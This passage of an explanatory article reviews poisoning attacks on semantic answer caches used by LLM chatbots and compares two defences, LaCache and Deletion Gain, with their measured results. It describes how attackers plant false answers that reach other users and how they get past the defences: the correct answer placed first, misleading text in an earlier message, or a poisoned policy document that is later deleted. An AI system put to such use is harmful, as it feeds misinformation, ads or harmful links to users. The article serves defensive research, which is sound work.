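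The paper supports this with a lower bound on wrong matches. Let h be the probability that a new question matches a particular entry, and let r be the probability that the entry's answer would be right for a new question. Then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − r/h

If an answer is right for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of the matches are wrong. This bound is correct but too weak for the argument, because it is zero whenever the cache returns the answer for 2% of questions or fewer. It does not rule out a perfect cache that matches every paraphrase of a question and nothing else.

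An answer cache only has to separate questions that need different answers, whereas a hash must separate all different texts. The cache can therefore accept paraphrases without returning wrong answers. Matching questions by the distance between their embeddings puts this at risk, because that distance is not a reliable way to distinguish a harmless rewording from a small addition that changes the answer.

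The defences tested in the paper kept this method of matching. The researchers added a secret random string to every text before embedding it, so an attacker could not reproduce the keys exactly. This lowered the hit rate on GPTCache by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from poisoning another's answers but removes most of the savings, since people rarely ask the same question twice.

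### Comparing the start of the answer

LaCache, published in August 2026, keeps the similarity test and adds a check on the answer. Each entry also stores a key computed from the first 20 tokens of its answer. When a new question matches an entry, a small model drafts the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if the two openings are similar enough, which by default means a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 using BGE-large embeddings. Otherwise, the main model answers the question and can reuse part of the draft.

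The defence is based on the idea that an attacker can adjust a question freely but can't easily make a harmful answer begin like the correct one. Liang and colleagues tested it against CacheAttack and an optimised version of Guanlong Wu and colleagues' instruction to ignore the question. Among requests that had produced the intended false answer, 79% to 95% matched the victim's question without the defence, and 0% to 4% matched with it. The optimised attack with invented background did better against the defence, matching 14% of the time. The defence also reduced the share of honest paraphrases that matched, from 95–100% to 85–93%.

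Drafting and checking the opening took 68.6 milliseconds per question, or 50.0 with a smaller draft model. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache retains 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an unprotected semantic cache.

They also prove that LaCache detects an attack with high probability if the false answer is far enough from the correct one in embedding space and the difference shows in the first 20 tokens. An attacker can try to break either condition.

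To break the condition about the opening, Liang and colleagues had the model write the standard answer first, then the false statement. This got past the whole system in 17.0% of attempts. In 29 of the 34 successful cases, the reader would see the complete correct answer before the false statement, which often contradicted it. That makes the attack less persuasive, but it could still deliver an advertisement or a harmful link.

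The condition about distance is a bigger problem for factual answers. Two of Liang and colleagues' examples falsely give Sydney as the capital of Australia and 80 degrees Celsius as the boiling point of water at sea level. Their similarities to the openings of the genuine answers are 0.824 and 0.827, both above the default threshold of 0.70, so LaCache would return them. A false return period of 90 days instead of 30 would probably pass for the same reason.

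### Deleting part of the stored question

*Similarity Is Not Validity*, published in September 2026, describes a defence that looks for the text an attacker added. Three of its authors also wrote the CacheAttack paper. Zhang, Yao and colleagues observe that a poisoned entry usually combines a version of the victim's question with extra content that produces the false answer. If the cache deletes the extra content, the rest should be closer to the victim's question, whereas deleting part of an honest paraphrase usually moves it further away.

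They call this measure Deletion Gain. For a stored question k and a new question q,

DG(k, q) = max cos( E(s), E(q) ) − cos( E(k), E(q) )

where s ranges over shortened versions of k. In one example, the attacker had asked when a man died and put a false year at the end. Deleting the year raised the similarity to the victim's question from 0.974 to 0.996. The gain of 0.022 was well above the limit of 0.003, so the cache flagged the entry.

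Deleting harmless text such as "please tell me" from a stored question also produces a gain. A second test, the Answer Check, therefore checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. It looks for words from the deleted text that appear in the answer but not in the new question, and for a drop in similarity between the stored question and its answer after the deletion. The cache rejects a match only if both tests flag it. On honest questions with added instructions, Deletion Gain alone wrongly rejected 48% to 94% of matches, while the two tests together rejected 6% to 13%.

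Zhang and colleagues compared their defence with others, setting each to reject about 5% of legitimate matches. The table shows the share of poisoned entries each defence blocked with the E5 model. The first attack is their own, and inserts a false answer into a question of normal length.

| Defence | False answer worked into the question | Guanlong Wu and colleagues' attack | CacheAttack | Added time per match |
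|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| Secret string added before embedding | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | none |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model compares the two questions | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.021 ms |

LaCache did far worse here than in its own tests. The studies used different models and questions, but the difference in false answers is probably the main reason. Liang and colleagues mixed misinformation with refusals, advertisements and attacks on a company's reputation, which seldom resemble the correct answer. The first two attacks in this table instead replaced a fact with another of the same type, such as one date with another. The time listed for LaCache is for its slower version, without the draft model.

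Deletion Gain and the Answer Check reduced the share of poisoned entries that delivered a false answer from 30.0% to 0.6% for the attack in the first column, from 80.2% to 2.6% for Guanlong Wu and colleagues' attack, and from 91.6% to 1.4% for CacheAttack. An attacker who knew the rules and received a score for each attempt succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 26.2% without the defence. One who also knew the victim's exact question succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7%.

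The defence is fast at lookup because the cache does most of the computation when it stores an entry. It splits the question into m segments and embeds every run of consecutive segments except the full question, which gives m(m + 1)/2 − 1 shortened versions. Four segments give 9 versions and sixteen give 135. Each entry needs between 11 and 104 kilobytes of extra storage, depending on the settings.

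### Inherent, or a fault of one design?

These results weaken the claim that an answer cache can't both tolerate paraphrases and resist collisions. LaCache and Deletion Gain still match reworded questions, and each blocks most of the attacks it was designed for. The claim holds much better for caches that compare only embeddings. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs of question embeddings blocked 61.5% of the poisoned entries from their own attack, while one that used the measurements from Deletion Gain and the Answer Check blocked 96.7%. Embeddings discard some of the information in the text, and comparing them can't recover it.

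Another trade-off remains, because checking stored answers more thoroughly reduces how much the cache saves. The most reliable check, answering the question again, would make the cache pointless. LaCache does a small part of that work and Deletion Gain avoids it, but each relies on an assumption about how false answers arise.

Neither defence solves the broader problem that a cache can return the wrong answer even without an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues replayed prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, 84.2% of the matches at a threshold of 0.90 were wrong by the benchmark's labels. Their defence rejected 30.6% of all matches, so roughly two-thirds of the wrong ones would still have reached users.

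Deletion Gain also works only if the cache key contains everything the attacker wrote. If a chatbot uses only the latest message as the key, an attacker can put the misleading text in an earlier message and then ask an ordinary question. The cache then stores the false answer under that question, which contains no suspicious text to delete.

A poisoned corpus could have the same effect. An attacker could upload a policy that gives the return period as 90 days, ask the usual question about laptops, and then delete the policy. If the system checks its cache before retrieving documents, the false answer can remain after the document is gone. Deletion Gain would find no added text, because the cached question is one that any customer might have typed. If the system retrieved documents first, LaCache could draft a new opening from the current ones, but "30 days" and "90 days" may be too similar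 for it to reject the old answer. Neither paper tested this case. An operator could prevent it by recording which documents each cached answer came from and deleting the answer whenever one of them changes.
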